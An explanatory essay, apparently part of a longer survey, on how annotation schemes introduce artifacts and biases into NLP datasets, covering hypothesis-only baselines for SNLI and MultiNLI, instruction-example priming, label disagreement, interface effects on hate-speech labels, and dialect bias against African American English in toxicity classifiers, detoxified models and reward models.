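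The best-studied datasets are for natural language inference, the task of deciding what follows from a sentence. Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if the premise makes it false, and "neutral" if the premise does neither.

### How workers wrote SNLI and MultiNLI

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains about 570,000 sentence pairs. The premises are captions of Flickr photos. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. Each new caption got its label from the box the worker typed it in, so the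 three labels were equally common.

The instructions illustrated the task with a single caption, "Two dogs are running through a field". They gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as one that might be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one.

For about a tenth of the pairs, four other workers also chose a label, and the gold label was the one with at least three of the five votes. It matched the writer's label in 91.2% of these pairs and differed from it in 6.8%, while 2% had no majority. All five workers agreed on 58.3% of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa but for more than two annotators, was 0.77 for contradiction and 0.72 for entailment, but only 0.60 for neutral.

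Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) repeated the procedure in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, with 387 workers and premises from ten genres of English, including telephone calls, government documents and fiction. Their corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs, and its agreement figures are almost identical to SNLI's.

These checks tested whether each label suited its pair, so they could not reveal a pattern across pairs. For example, a worker who contradicts every caption with a sentence starting with "Nobody" gives a correct label each time.

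### Guessing the label without the premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, illustrate the problem with one SNLI premise, "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". The worker's three hypotheses each contain a clue to the label:

| Label | Hypothesis | Clue |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "There are at least three people on a loading dock." | Vaguer number, no mention of gender |
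| Neutral | "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." | An added purpose |
| Contradiction | "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." | Negation |

To find out how common such clues are, the researchers trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses and their labels, without the premises. Its only input was the words and two-word sequences in each hypothesis. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, against 34.3% for a program that always gives the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% for the kinds of text in the training data and 52.3% for other kinds, against about 35% for always giving the most common label.

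Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check with a neural network on ten datasets. Workers wrote the hypotheses in only two of them. The table's MultiNLI result is on development data from the same kinds of text as the training data; the other results are on test data.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Labelled pairs | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Most common label |
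|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Workers | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | Word substitution | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| JOCI | Automatic generation | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | Rewriting rules | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Simplified captions | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
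| ADD-1 | Adjectives added or removed | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | Pronouns replaced | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

SNLI and MultiNLI have the largest relative gains, which suggests that the writing task is a cause. But artifacts can also arise without human writers. In FN+, a program made false hypotheses by swapping in unsuitable words, and some were ungrammatical ("That is the way the system creations"), so a classifier could spot them by their grammar. In SPR, the hypothesis-only model beat 80.6%, the best published result for systems that also used the premise. Some of its accuracy may come from general knowledge. For example, one SPR hypothesis is that a judge was aware of a dismissal, which would usually be true whatever the premise.

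The four datasets with no gain are also the four smallest, so the network may have had too few examples to find their patterns. There is evidence of this for SICK. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI scored 0.625 on SICK, where chance is 0.5. Some of the clues in SNLI therefore also work in SICK, which different people built by a different method.

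### Give-away words

The simplest way to find a give-away word is to count how often it occurs with each label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every SNLI hypothesis containing "nobody is" has the label "contradiction". Raw proportions are misleading for rare words, however, since a word that occurs once always has a perfect record. Gururangan's team instead used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

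PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

They first added 100 to every count. Suppose one word occurs 10 times and another 1,000 times, both only in contradictions. Without the adjustment, both have a PMI of log 3, or about 1.10, because each label makes up a third of the data. With it, the rare word's counts for the three labels are 110, 100 and 100, and its PMI falls to about 0.06. The common word's counts are 1,100, 100 and 100, and its PMI falls only to about 0.93.

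The words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI included "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", general terms that fit dogs, guitars and beaches. Neutral hypotheses tended to include adjectives and superlatives such as "tall" and "favorite", which add a plausible detail. "Nobody" and "sleeping" were associated with contradiction, as was "cat", probably because many of the photos show dogs. No single word was very frequent, so the classifier's accuracy came from many small clues. Length was also a clue. Counting punctuation marks as words, the median neutral hypothesis had 9 words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses had 7 or fewer.

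Several of these habits match the example about the dogs in the field. The sample answers replace dogs with "animals", mention the outdoors, drop the number of dogs and add a purpose ("to catch a stick"). Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers. Workers who wanted to finish quickly might have found the same shortcuts without the example, and the study had no group that worked without it. Either way, the pattern comes from the annotation scheme, which includes the example and the demand for three sentences per caption.

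### Whether trained models relied on the clues

A full model, which sees both sentences, can ignore the clues. To test whether full models do so, Gururangan's team divided the test data into "easy" items, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" items, which it had got wrong. The best full model tested scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI items with text similar to the training data, it scored 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones.

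The researchers conclude that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts". The gap is consistent with this but probably overstates the effect. A model that copied the hypothesis-only classifier would get every hard item wrong, so the full model must also have used the premises to score 72.7% on them. The hard items may also include more pairs with doubtful labels, which would lower any model's score.

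Deleting the easy items from the training data does not solve the problem. If developers removed every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining hypotheses with that word would all be neutral or entailed, and the word would become a clue to those labels. Models also learn true things from many easy items, such as that a dog is an animal. The problem lies in the proportions of the data, so it can occur even when every item is correct.

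The evidence on later, extensively pretrained models is mixed. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) removed the premises from MultiNLI's development data and found that three pretrained models scored between 35.2% and 35.5%, no better than always guessing the most common label. An older network without this pretraining scored 45.2%. The paper interprets the low scores as a sign that the pretrained models did not exploit artifacts. But the scores may only mean that models trained on pairs behave oddly without the premise, and the same models could still rely on the word "nobody" when the premise is present.

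*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) tries to fix the problem during training by giving less weight to examples that are easy for a hypothesis-only model. This reduced agreement with the hypothesis-only model, as the paper measures it, from 49.85% to 45.00%. The paper calls the reduction substantial, although most of the agreement remained.

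Another approach is to change how workers write the data. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) had workers write hypotheses meant to fool an existing model, in three rounds. A model trained on the hypotheses alone scored 51.0% on the first round's test items, 20 points below the full model, which also read the premises. The clues in the hypotheses were weaker than in SNLI, but on the second round the full model gained almost nothing from reading the premise, scoring 43.3% against 42.6%. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of the test items, since training on the same data worked well for MultiNLI.

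### What three labels cannot express

The sentences "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if they describe the same event and are neutral if they don't. Bowman and colleagues point out that neither assumption works as a general rule. If annotators always assume a single event, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts one about somebody's lunch, but if they never assume one, almost no pair counts as a contradiction.

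SNLI largely avoids the problem by having both sentences describe one photo. This assumes that anything important the caption leaves out is absent from the scene. If the caption describes two dogs in a field, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is false only if the pets are those dogs. MultiNLI kept the same three labels for text without photos. One of its premises is "I am a lacto-vegetarian", and the hypothesis is that the speaker enjoys cheese too much to give up dairy. Most annotators chose neutral, but one chose entailment.

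Researchers who use the labels do not always define them the same way. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes neutral pairs as unrelated and contradictions as pairs in which the hypothesis does not follow. The original workers, however, wrote sentences that might be true for neutral and sentences that were definitely false for contradiction. By the later definition, the puppies chasing a stick would be a poor example of neutral, since they are clearly related to the dogs in the field.

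The dispute over how precisely to define the inference task dates to the mid-2000s, according to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. Annie Zaenen and her co-authors wanted rules about how much world knowledge annotators may use, while Christopher Manning preferred a task that untrained people would find natural. SNLI and MultiNLI followed Manning's approach, so some of their annotators' disagreement comes from questions that the guidelines deliberately left open.

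In 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether this disagreement was noise. They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and showed each pair to 50 people. Raters set a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true", using the middle when the premise left the hypothesis open. After they removed unreliable raters and adjusted for how each person used the scale, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

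If raters only err around one true answer, their ratings should form a single bell curve. For each pair, the researchers set aside ten ratings, fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture of as many curves as seemed necessary to the rest, and checked which model better predicted the ten. For most pairs, the two models did equally well. Where they differed, the mixture usually predicted better, so the extra peaks also appeared in other people's ratings. Averaging the ratings hides this kind of split. If half the raters are certain that a hypothesis is true and half think it is open, the average falls at "probably true", a view that none of them holds.

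With few annotators, a majority vote can also depend on chance. Suppose that 60% of people would label a pair neutral and 40% entailment. A panel of five would choose entailment about 32% of the time, and a panel of 100 only about 2%. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) collected 100 labels per item for the ChaosNLI dataset. In its SNLI and MultiNLI items, only three of the original five labels had agreed, so its level of disagreement is not typical of either corpus.

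The VariErr study, which separated annotation errors from defensible differences, took its items from ChaosNLI. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried to find the errors automatically. GPT-4 did best but was still worse than people, so developers cannot assume that the disagreement left after a model cleans the labels is genuine.

Explanations also show what annotators disagree about. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators gave legitimate reasons for labels that differed from the original ones. For one pair, they disagreed about whether "most" in the premise justified "a large following" in the hypothesis. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found cases where annotators chose different labels but explained them in similar ways. These annotators may understand the sentences the same way and differ only on where "neutral" ends. Clearer label definitions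 might remove that difference, whereas collecting more labels per item would only measure it.

### Examples in the instructions

Gururangan's suspicion about the dogs in the field rested on one example. Parmar and colleagues examined the question more widely in their study of 14 datasets, which found that workers often repeated the dominant wording of the instruction examples. Several of the datasets test reading comprehension, including Quoref, which requires working out which person or thing a phrase refers to, and DROP, which requires counting or calculating.

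| Dataset | Dominant wording | Instruction examples | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoref | "What is the name", with variants such as "full name" | 36.4% | 57% | 60% |
| DROP | "How many" with field goals, yards, points, touchdowns or years | 70% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

In Quoref, four of the 11 examples in the instructions used the pattern, compared with well over half of the workers' questions.

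The match could have another cause, since researchers choose examples that resemble the questions they want, and anyone who writes counting questions about a football report will probably ask about yards and touchdowns. Parmar's team therefore ran a control in which ten graduate students in natural language processing wrote five questions per task from instructions with and without examples. For Quoref's task, the dominant wording accounted for 32% of questions with examples and 8% without. For an MC-TACO task about how long events last, "how long" accounted for 68% with examples and 38% without. The control was small, covered two tasks and did not use crowdworkers. But it is the best evidence that the examples caused part of the pattern, because it varied the instructions while keeping the task the same.

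The researchers then trained models only on questions with the dominant wording and compared their scores on questions with and without it. On average, the smaller models scored 24.5% lower on questions without that wording, and the larger ones 8.3% lower. These are relative drops, so a fall from 50 points to 40 would count as 20%.

The two averages are not quite comparable because only the first includes DROP, where the score fell from 75.7 to 31.8. The second excludes DROP because the researchers tested only one model on it. The table also shows the averages without DROP and the results for a second family of models, BART. The last two columns show results for models trained on all the questions.

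| Models | Pattern only, smaller | Pattern only, larger | All questions, smaller | All questions, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, with DROP in the smaller average | 24.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| T5, without DROP | 16% | 8% | 10% | 3% |
| BART | 27.9% | 22.2% | 10.5% | 10.4% |

Variety in the training data helped. On DROP, the gap disappeared when the model was trained on all the questions, and the model did slightly better on questions without the pattern.

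### Whether the gap would close in much larger models

The smaller T5 model has 220 million parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts), and the larger has 770 million. Current language models are far larger. Parmar and colleagues suggest that bigger models are less sensitive to the pattern because they learn more in pretraining. If the T5 trend continued, a much larger model would answer both kinds of question about equally well. That seems plausible, since pretraining exposes such a model to the same question in many wordings before it is trained on Quoref.

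Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, though, and BART's gap hardly changed when the models trained on all the questions. The comparison also mixes the effect of the pattern with the difficulty of the questions. On the ROPES dataset, the larger T5 model scored 64.2 on questions without the pattern and 59.0 on those with it. A cleaner test would use the same questions worded with and without the pattern.

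The gap also measures only how well a model answers questions. A model might answer every kind of question correctly and still begin most of its own questions with "What is the name". A reading-comprehension test would not detect this pattern, which matters more for a chatbot because it constantly generates text.

### Reuse in instruction tuning and as a reward

Developers have trained language models directly on these datasets through instruction tuning, which uses instructions paired with example answers. FLAN, a collection that Google researchers introduced in 2021, uses templates to turn older datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, into questions and answers. A template might present a premise and a hypothesis and ask whether the second follows from the first. Training makes the gold answer more probable, and the model can use anything in the prompt that helps predict it. If the word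 "nobody" in the hypothesis is enough, the model can learn to answer "no" without using the premise.

Natural Instructions, a collection by Swaroop Mishra and co-authors, reuses the instructions that crowdworkers had read. Parmar's team took the instructions for all 14 datasets from Mishra's work. A model trained on both the instructions and the data can therefore be exposed to a dominant pattern twice, in the instructions' examples and in the workers' questions. Parmar and colleagues raised this concern about instruction tuning but did not test it. They trained T5 and BART models on one dataset at a time, whereas an instruction-tuned model is trained on many tasks, and a clue from one dataset may be useless or misleading in the next. To measure the effect, researchers would have to tune two copies of a base model on the same collection, balancing the artifacts across labels for one copy,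 and compare the results on new prompts.

Inference data can also supply a reward for reinforcement learning. In 2023, Paul Roit and colleagues used an entailment classifier to train summarisation models in this way. The document served as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and a summary received a higher reward if the classifier predicted that the document entailed it. Human evaluators found the resulting summaries more faithful, but the researchers warned that greater consistency can make summaries less informative or closer to copies of the source.

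An artifact in the classifier could make this worse. Suppose a document reports that three firefighters rescued a dog. A classifier that has learned SNLI's clues might prefer "Some people helped an animal" to "Three firefighters rescued a dog", although the document supports both. But vague summaries alone would not prove the point. A vague sentence is harder to get wrong, so even a perfect judge of entailment gives a model little reason to be specific. The telling comparison would be between summaries that are equally specific and equally well supported, where only one contains the give-away words. (A reward model trained on preference data can pick up surface clues in a similar way.)

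### Language models as writers and annotators

The clearest recent evidence that the artifacts persist comes from datasets that language models wrote. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on SNLI, whose hypotheses were written by human workers, and tested them on hypotheses written by GPT-4. Both classifiers were more accurate on GPT-4's hypotheses than on the workers'. The simpler one scored 82% on GPT-4's and 64% on the workers', and the stronger one scored 88% and 72%.

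GPT-4 may have learned the habits from SNLI, which has been public since 2015. It may equally have found the same shortcuts independently, since negating a sentence is the easiest way to contradict it. The experiment shows that the artifacts recur in model-written data, but not whether GPT-4 got them from SNLI. Some clues were also new, such as a capitalised "There", which signalled entailment in the model-written data but not in SNLI.

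*SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, seems to be free of such clues. Two language models with 27 billion parameters scored 77–88% when given both sentences, but only 21–29% when given the hypothesis alone. The paper compares the lower scores with a chance level of 33.3% and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. However, these are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for each label. If the paper averages them equally over three equally common labels, a model that always answered "neutral" would score about 17%, so a score below 33% could just mean that the models gave one answer most of the time. Training a classifier on the hypotheses alone would be a stricter test.

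Language models can also replace the people who label the pairs. Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026), in *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, gave models the same instructions as human annotators and treated each response as a separate participant. They tried to produce variety by changing the generation settings, using different sizes of one model, and pooling different models. Groups of models could produce label distributions similar to people's, but the models made peculiar judgements of their own and disagreed in different places than people did. Their explanations were longer than people's and much less varied in style.

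*A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) is more favourable to model-written explanations and reports that information about human label variation can improve inference classifiers on data unlike their training data. The two findings are compatible, because explanations can help train a classifier even if they do not reproduce the variety of human explanations. A developer who uses them to train a chatbot would have more reason to worry about the missing variety, because the chatbot learns to write from them.

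*When LLMs Annotate* (Panahi et al., 2026) found that "neutral" was the hardest and least stable label for every model tested, just as it had the lowest agreement among SNLI's workers. Changing the order of premise and hypothesis in the prompt also affected how stable the labels were. Panahi and colleagues argue that disagreement between models often points to ambiguous or mistaken gold labels. That may be right when models differ over a pair like the one about the vegetarian. But when a model changes its answer only because the order of the sentences changed, the model or the prompt is more likely to be at fault. A developer who accepted those labels would add a new scheme bias to the old one.

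## Labels for toxic and offensive language

Annotators have less shared understanding of "toxic" and "offensive" than of the labels used for inference data. They may disagree about where "neutral" ends, but they roughly agree on what it means for one sentence to follow from another. Perspective, a toxicity scorer from Alphabet's Jigsaw, uses a typical definition of toxicity: rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that would probably make someone leave a discussion. People leave discussions for different reasons, so the designers of an annotation scheme have to decide whose reaction counts.

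Developers have used toxicity labels to filter language models' training text and to steer their output, so bias in the labels can pass fairly directly into the models. Much of the research on this bias uses a corpus of about 25,000 tweets that Thomas Davidson and co-authors published in 2017. Crowdworkers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. Other researchers later collected new labels for some of the tweets under different schemes.

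### Recording opinions or applying a policy

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two aims for annotation schemes. A descriptive scheme records what the annotators believe, so their disagreement is part of the result. A prescriptive scheme has annotators apply one belief, which the guidelines spell out, so disagreement means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. A researcher who studies opinions about hate speech needs a descriptive scheme, while a company that trains a program to enforce its content policy needs a prescriptive one. Such policies can be as long as the 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021.

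To compare the two, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Every annotator labelled the same 200 tweets from Davidson's corpus as hateful or not hateful.

| Group | Question | Further guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
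| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines made the difference. With only a short definition, annotators agreed as little as those who gave their personal opinions, and there was no systematic difference in which tweets divided the two groups. (The two agreement figures together imply that one label made up roughly four-fifths of the total in each group, hence the low kappas beside raw agreement above 70%.)

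Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets leave open whether annotators should give their own opinions (a descriptive scheme) or apply a set policy, so the labels neither capture a range of opinion nor reflect one policy consistently. Taking a majority vote over descriptive labels discards the minority opinions that the scheme was meant to collect. Descriptive schemes are also expensive to do properly, because a fair sample of opinion on each text requires dozens or hundreds of annotators. One study gathered toxicity labels from 641 annotators, but for only 15 texts.

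The prescriptive group's kappa of 0.78 measures agreement among annotators, not the quality of the policy they followed, and the experiment did not train a model on the labels. Developers who ask annotators which of two chatbot responses is better also have to choose between collecting personal opinions and having annotators apply a set policy. If they ask a short question with a brief definition, they will probably get personal opinions, whether they want them or not.

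### Changing only the interface

Even when the definitions stay the same, the layout of the screen can change the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) collected new labels for 3,000 of Davidson's tweets from 917 annotators. All the annotators read the same definitions and examples, but each was randomly assigned one of five interfaces. Three annotators labelled each tweet in each interface, and they could label a tweet as both hateful and offensive.

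| Interface | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A: both categories on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

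The share of positive labels varied by about seven percentage points for both categories. It was lowest when both categories appeared on a single screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common layout because it needs the fewest clicks. Annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the categories side by side may have made them think too hard about the difference. The hate speech button always came first, so the researchers cannot tell these explanations apart. Annotators who went through their tweets twice found more of whichever category they looked for first. This would be consistent with fatigue, but the researchers did not test for it.

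An earlier experiment by Jacob Beck and co-authors, which Kern and colleagues summarise, also found that layout mattered. On a single screen, annotators labelled 41.3% of tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive. With two screens, the figures were 46.6% and 35.4% when hate speech came first, and 39.3% and 33.8% when offensive language came first. The single screen produced the most offensive-language labels in this experiment but the fewest in the later one, so a developer could not use either set of figures to correct for the layout of another project.

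Kern's team then trained BERT, a pretrained model with about 110 million parameters, separately on each interface's labels for the same 2,250 tweets, using ten random seeds each. This is close to a direct test of whether a scheme's biases carry over to a model, since only the scheme changes. They tested the models on the other 750 tweets, using the labels from all five interfaces together. For offensive language, models trained on single-screen labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on offensive and on inoffensive tweets) of 0.772, compared with 0.792 to 0.802 for the other models. For hate speech, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.681 to 0.704.

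The models' predictions agreed with one another more than the annotators' labels had. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between pairs of interfaces, first for the most common label of each tweet and then for the models' predictions.

| Pairs of interfaces | Labels | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, all pairs | 0.48–0.60 | 0.75–0.84 |
| Offensive language, pairs among B, C, D and E | 0.70–0.74 | 0.86–0.90 |
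| Offensive language, A paired with each of the others | 0.63–0.66 | 0.68–0.75 |

Much of the disagreement between interfaces was probably noise that training averaged out, since only three people labelled each tweet in each interface. The exception was the single-screen interface, where the offensive-language labels differed from the rest and the models trained on them did too.

That is evidence of transfer, but it is weaker than the evidence from Manning's part-of-speech taggers. Each tagger did best on the kind of labels it was trained on, whereas Kern's models did no better on test labels from their own interface than on labels from the others. Kern's paper also doesn't report how closely two models trained on the same interface agree, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining gap comes from the random seed.

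### African American English in toxicity labels

A more serious bias concerns African American English (AAE), a dialect spoken by many African Americans and some other people. It has its own rules of grammar and pronunciation, and some words that outsiders find offensive are harmless in it. For example, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" as 6% toxic and its AAE equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", as 95%.

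The researchers examined Davidson's corpus and a second one of about 100,000 tweets. They used an automatic detector to estimate the probability that each tweet was in African American English. Su Lin Blodgett and co-authors had trained the detector on 60 million tweets with known locations, using census data on race and ethnicity. The estimated probability correlated with the label "offensive" in Davidson's corpus at 0.42 and with "abusive" in the second corpus at 0.36. Its correlations with the hate speech labels were much weaker, at −0.06 in Davidson's corpus and 0.14 in the second.

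This correlation may come partly from how the tweets were collected, so it does not prove that annotators misjudged the dialect. Davidson's team found tweets using 1,000 terms from a hate speech database, so the AAE tweets in the corpus may contain more of those terms than AAE tweets usually do. Whatever the cause, a classifier trained on the corpus can learn to treat the dialect as a clue to the label, much as inference models learned to treat the word "nobody".

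Sap's team trained a neural network on each corpus and found that this had happened. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier wrongly marked 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, against 9.0% of those in White-aligned English, the detector's name for the mainstream variety. The second wrongly marked 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive. These errors go beyond the annotators' own judgements, because the annotators had not given the tweets those labels. Overall accuracy hid the problem, since the first classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on White-aligned ones (87.5%). This was presumably because annotators had labelled most of the AAE tweets offensive.

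The pattern held on tweets outside the two corpora. In a collection of 56 million tweets, the first classifier gave tweets in African American English (AAE) an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for mainstream tweets. In a second collection, where users had reported their own race, the averages were 20.0% for tweets by African American users and 13.5% for tweets by White users.

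### Telling annotators the dialect

Sap and colleagues also changed the annotation scheme. Crowdworkers judged 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five judgements per tweet in each. A control group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw the detector's estimate of the tweet's dialect, and a third saw the tweet with a note on the author's likely race.

| AAE tweets judged offensive ("yes") | Control | Dialect shown | Likely race shown |
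|---|---|---|---|
| To anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| To the annotator | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made annotators less likely to judge that a tweet could offend someone, but only the note on race clearly changed whether they were offended themselves.

Besides a fact about the author, the instructions for the second and third groups included the advice that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority speaker uses them. The version about race also gave worked examples, including a tweet containing "my black ass" that was labeled "not toxic". Part of the effect may therefore come from a new policy rather than from better information, and the experiment cannot separate the two. About three-quarters of the workers were White, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The researchers did not train a classifier on the new labels, so nobody knows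 how much of the gap in false positives those labels would have removed.

Toxicity labels also seem to depend on who assigns them. Röttger and colleagues cite findings that non-Black annotators are more likely than Black annotators to rate African American English as toxic.

### Objections to the dialect studies

The dialect detector makes mistakes. Its estimates had a correlation of only 0.21 with tweet authors' self-reported race, although that is partly because African Americans do not write every tweet in AAE. Random mistakes would make the association with toxicity look weaker than it is. But if the detector, which relies on individual words, treats swearing as a sign of AAE, it would create the association by itself. Many studies share this risk. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) and *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*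 (2021) both take their dialect labels from Blodgett's work, so their agreement with Sap and colleagues is weaker evidence than it seems. The self-reported data avoid this problem and still show a gap between the groups, though a smaller one.

To test whether a few particular words explained the result, Sap's team removed all the tweets containing a given word, recalculated the correlations, and repeated this for every word in the vocabulary. Almost all the correlations remained. The exception was the correlation between AAE and the label "hateful" in the second corpus, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without two forms of a racial slur that many Black speakers use among themselves. This check would miss a group of words that produce the correlation together. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* covers five corpora and compares tweets that contain the same keywords.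 In most cases the gap between dialects shrank but did not disappear.

Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, added controls for grammar, types of vocabulary and meaning, and tested six scoring methods on tweets, YouTube data and transcribed interviews. Most of the methods were still biased against African American English (AAE) expressions.

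The size of the bias depends heavily on the tweets tested. Perspective's toxicity scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 in Davidson's corpus, but at only 0.06 in a random sample of 100,000 tweets from the large collection. The lower figure is a better guide to ordinary tweets, because Davidson's corpus consists of text that people had already singled out as suspicious.

### Filtering and steering language models

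*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) examined how toxicity labels carry over into GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. It used a public dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity to test four methods of making the model less toxic. The first continued training GPT-2 on comments labelled non-toxic. The second, PPLM, used a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it wrote. The third, GeDi, combined GPT-2's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text. The fourth generated ten continuations and kept the one that a classifier scored as least toxic.

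They measured the damage with perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text easier to predict:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ_i log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_(i−1)) )

Here N is the number of words or word pieces, and p is the probability the model gave each one, given the ones before it. A model that always splits its probability equally among 20 possible words has a perplexity of 20.

All the methods made GPT-2 less toxic, and the methods that change its probabilities also made harmless text harder for it to predict. The increase was much larger for harmless AAE tweets than for their mainstream equivalents. Tweets that mention minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim", suffered in the same way: PPLM multiplied perplexity by 4.3 on these and by 2.1 on mainstream tweets. Before any detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on AAE as on mainstream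 English. As the researchers increased the strength of GeDi, the ratio rose to almost 400. (That is an extreme setting, at which the model would be of little use to AAE speakers.)

Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 tweets with GPT-2's. They judged the continuations of AAE tweets worse in topic, fluency and style than those of mainstream tweets. They preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often on AAE prompts as on mainstream ones.

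The base model was the same throughout, so pretraining can explain the initial threefold gap but not its growth. Xu and colleagues blame biased toxicity labels, in which AAE is too often marked as toxic. That is plausible, but they did not repeat the experiment with corrected labels. The training data were online comments and the test data were tweets, and AAE tweets may resemble the comments less than mainstream tweets do. If so, even perfect labels would leave part of the gap.

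Developers can also use toxicity scores to filter pretraining data. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on web text after removing documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold kept 22% of the documents. The chance of at least one toxic passage in 25 continuations of a harmless prompt fell from 44% to 17%, as measured by Perspective. Human raters confirmed that the detoxified models were less toxic, but they often disagreed with the high scores Perspective still gave to some text after strong detoxification. The models also became worse at modelling text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects.

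In an experiment like this one, a bias from toxicity labels enters during pretraining, as annotators' preferences may have done with Qwen2.5. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open pretraining corpus of three trillion tokens whose developers checked their toxicity filter for dialect bias. They measured how often it flagged comments from Reddit forums about particular countries. This tests national varieties of English, but not dialects within a country, such as AAE.

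### Reward models and dialect

Most chatbot developers now shape tone and safety through preference data, so the same question arises for reward models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They translated the prompts and responses into African American English (AAE) using two sets of hand-written rules, one for grammar and one for spellings that reflect pronunciation.

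The 17 reward models picked the better response less often in African American English (AAE), by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, a model ranked a refusal to reveal a partner's phone PIN above a response containing the PIN, but reversed that ranking after translation into AAE.

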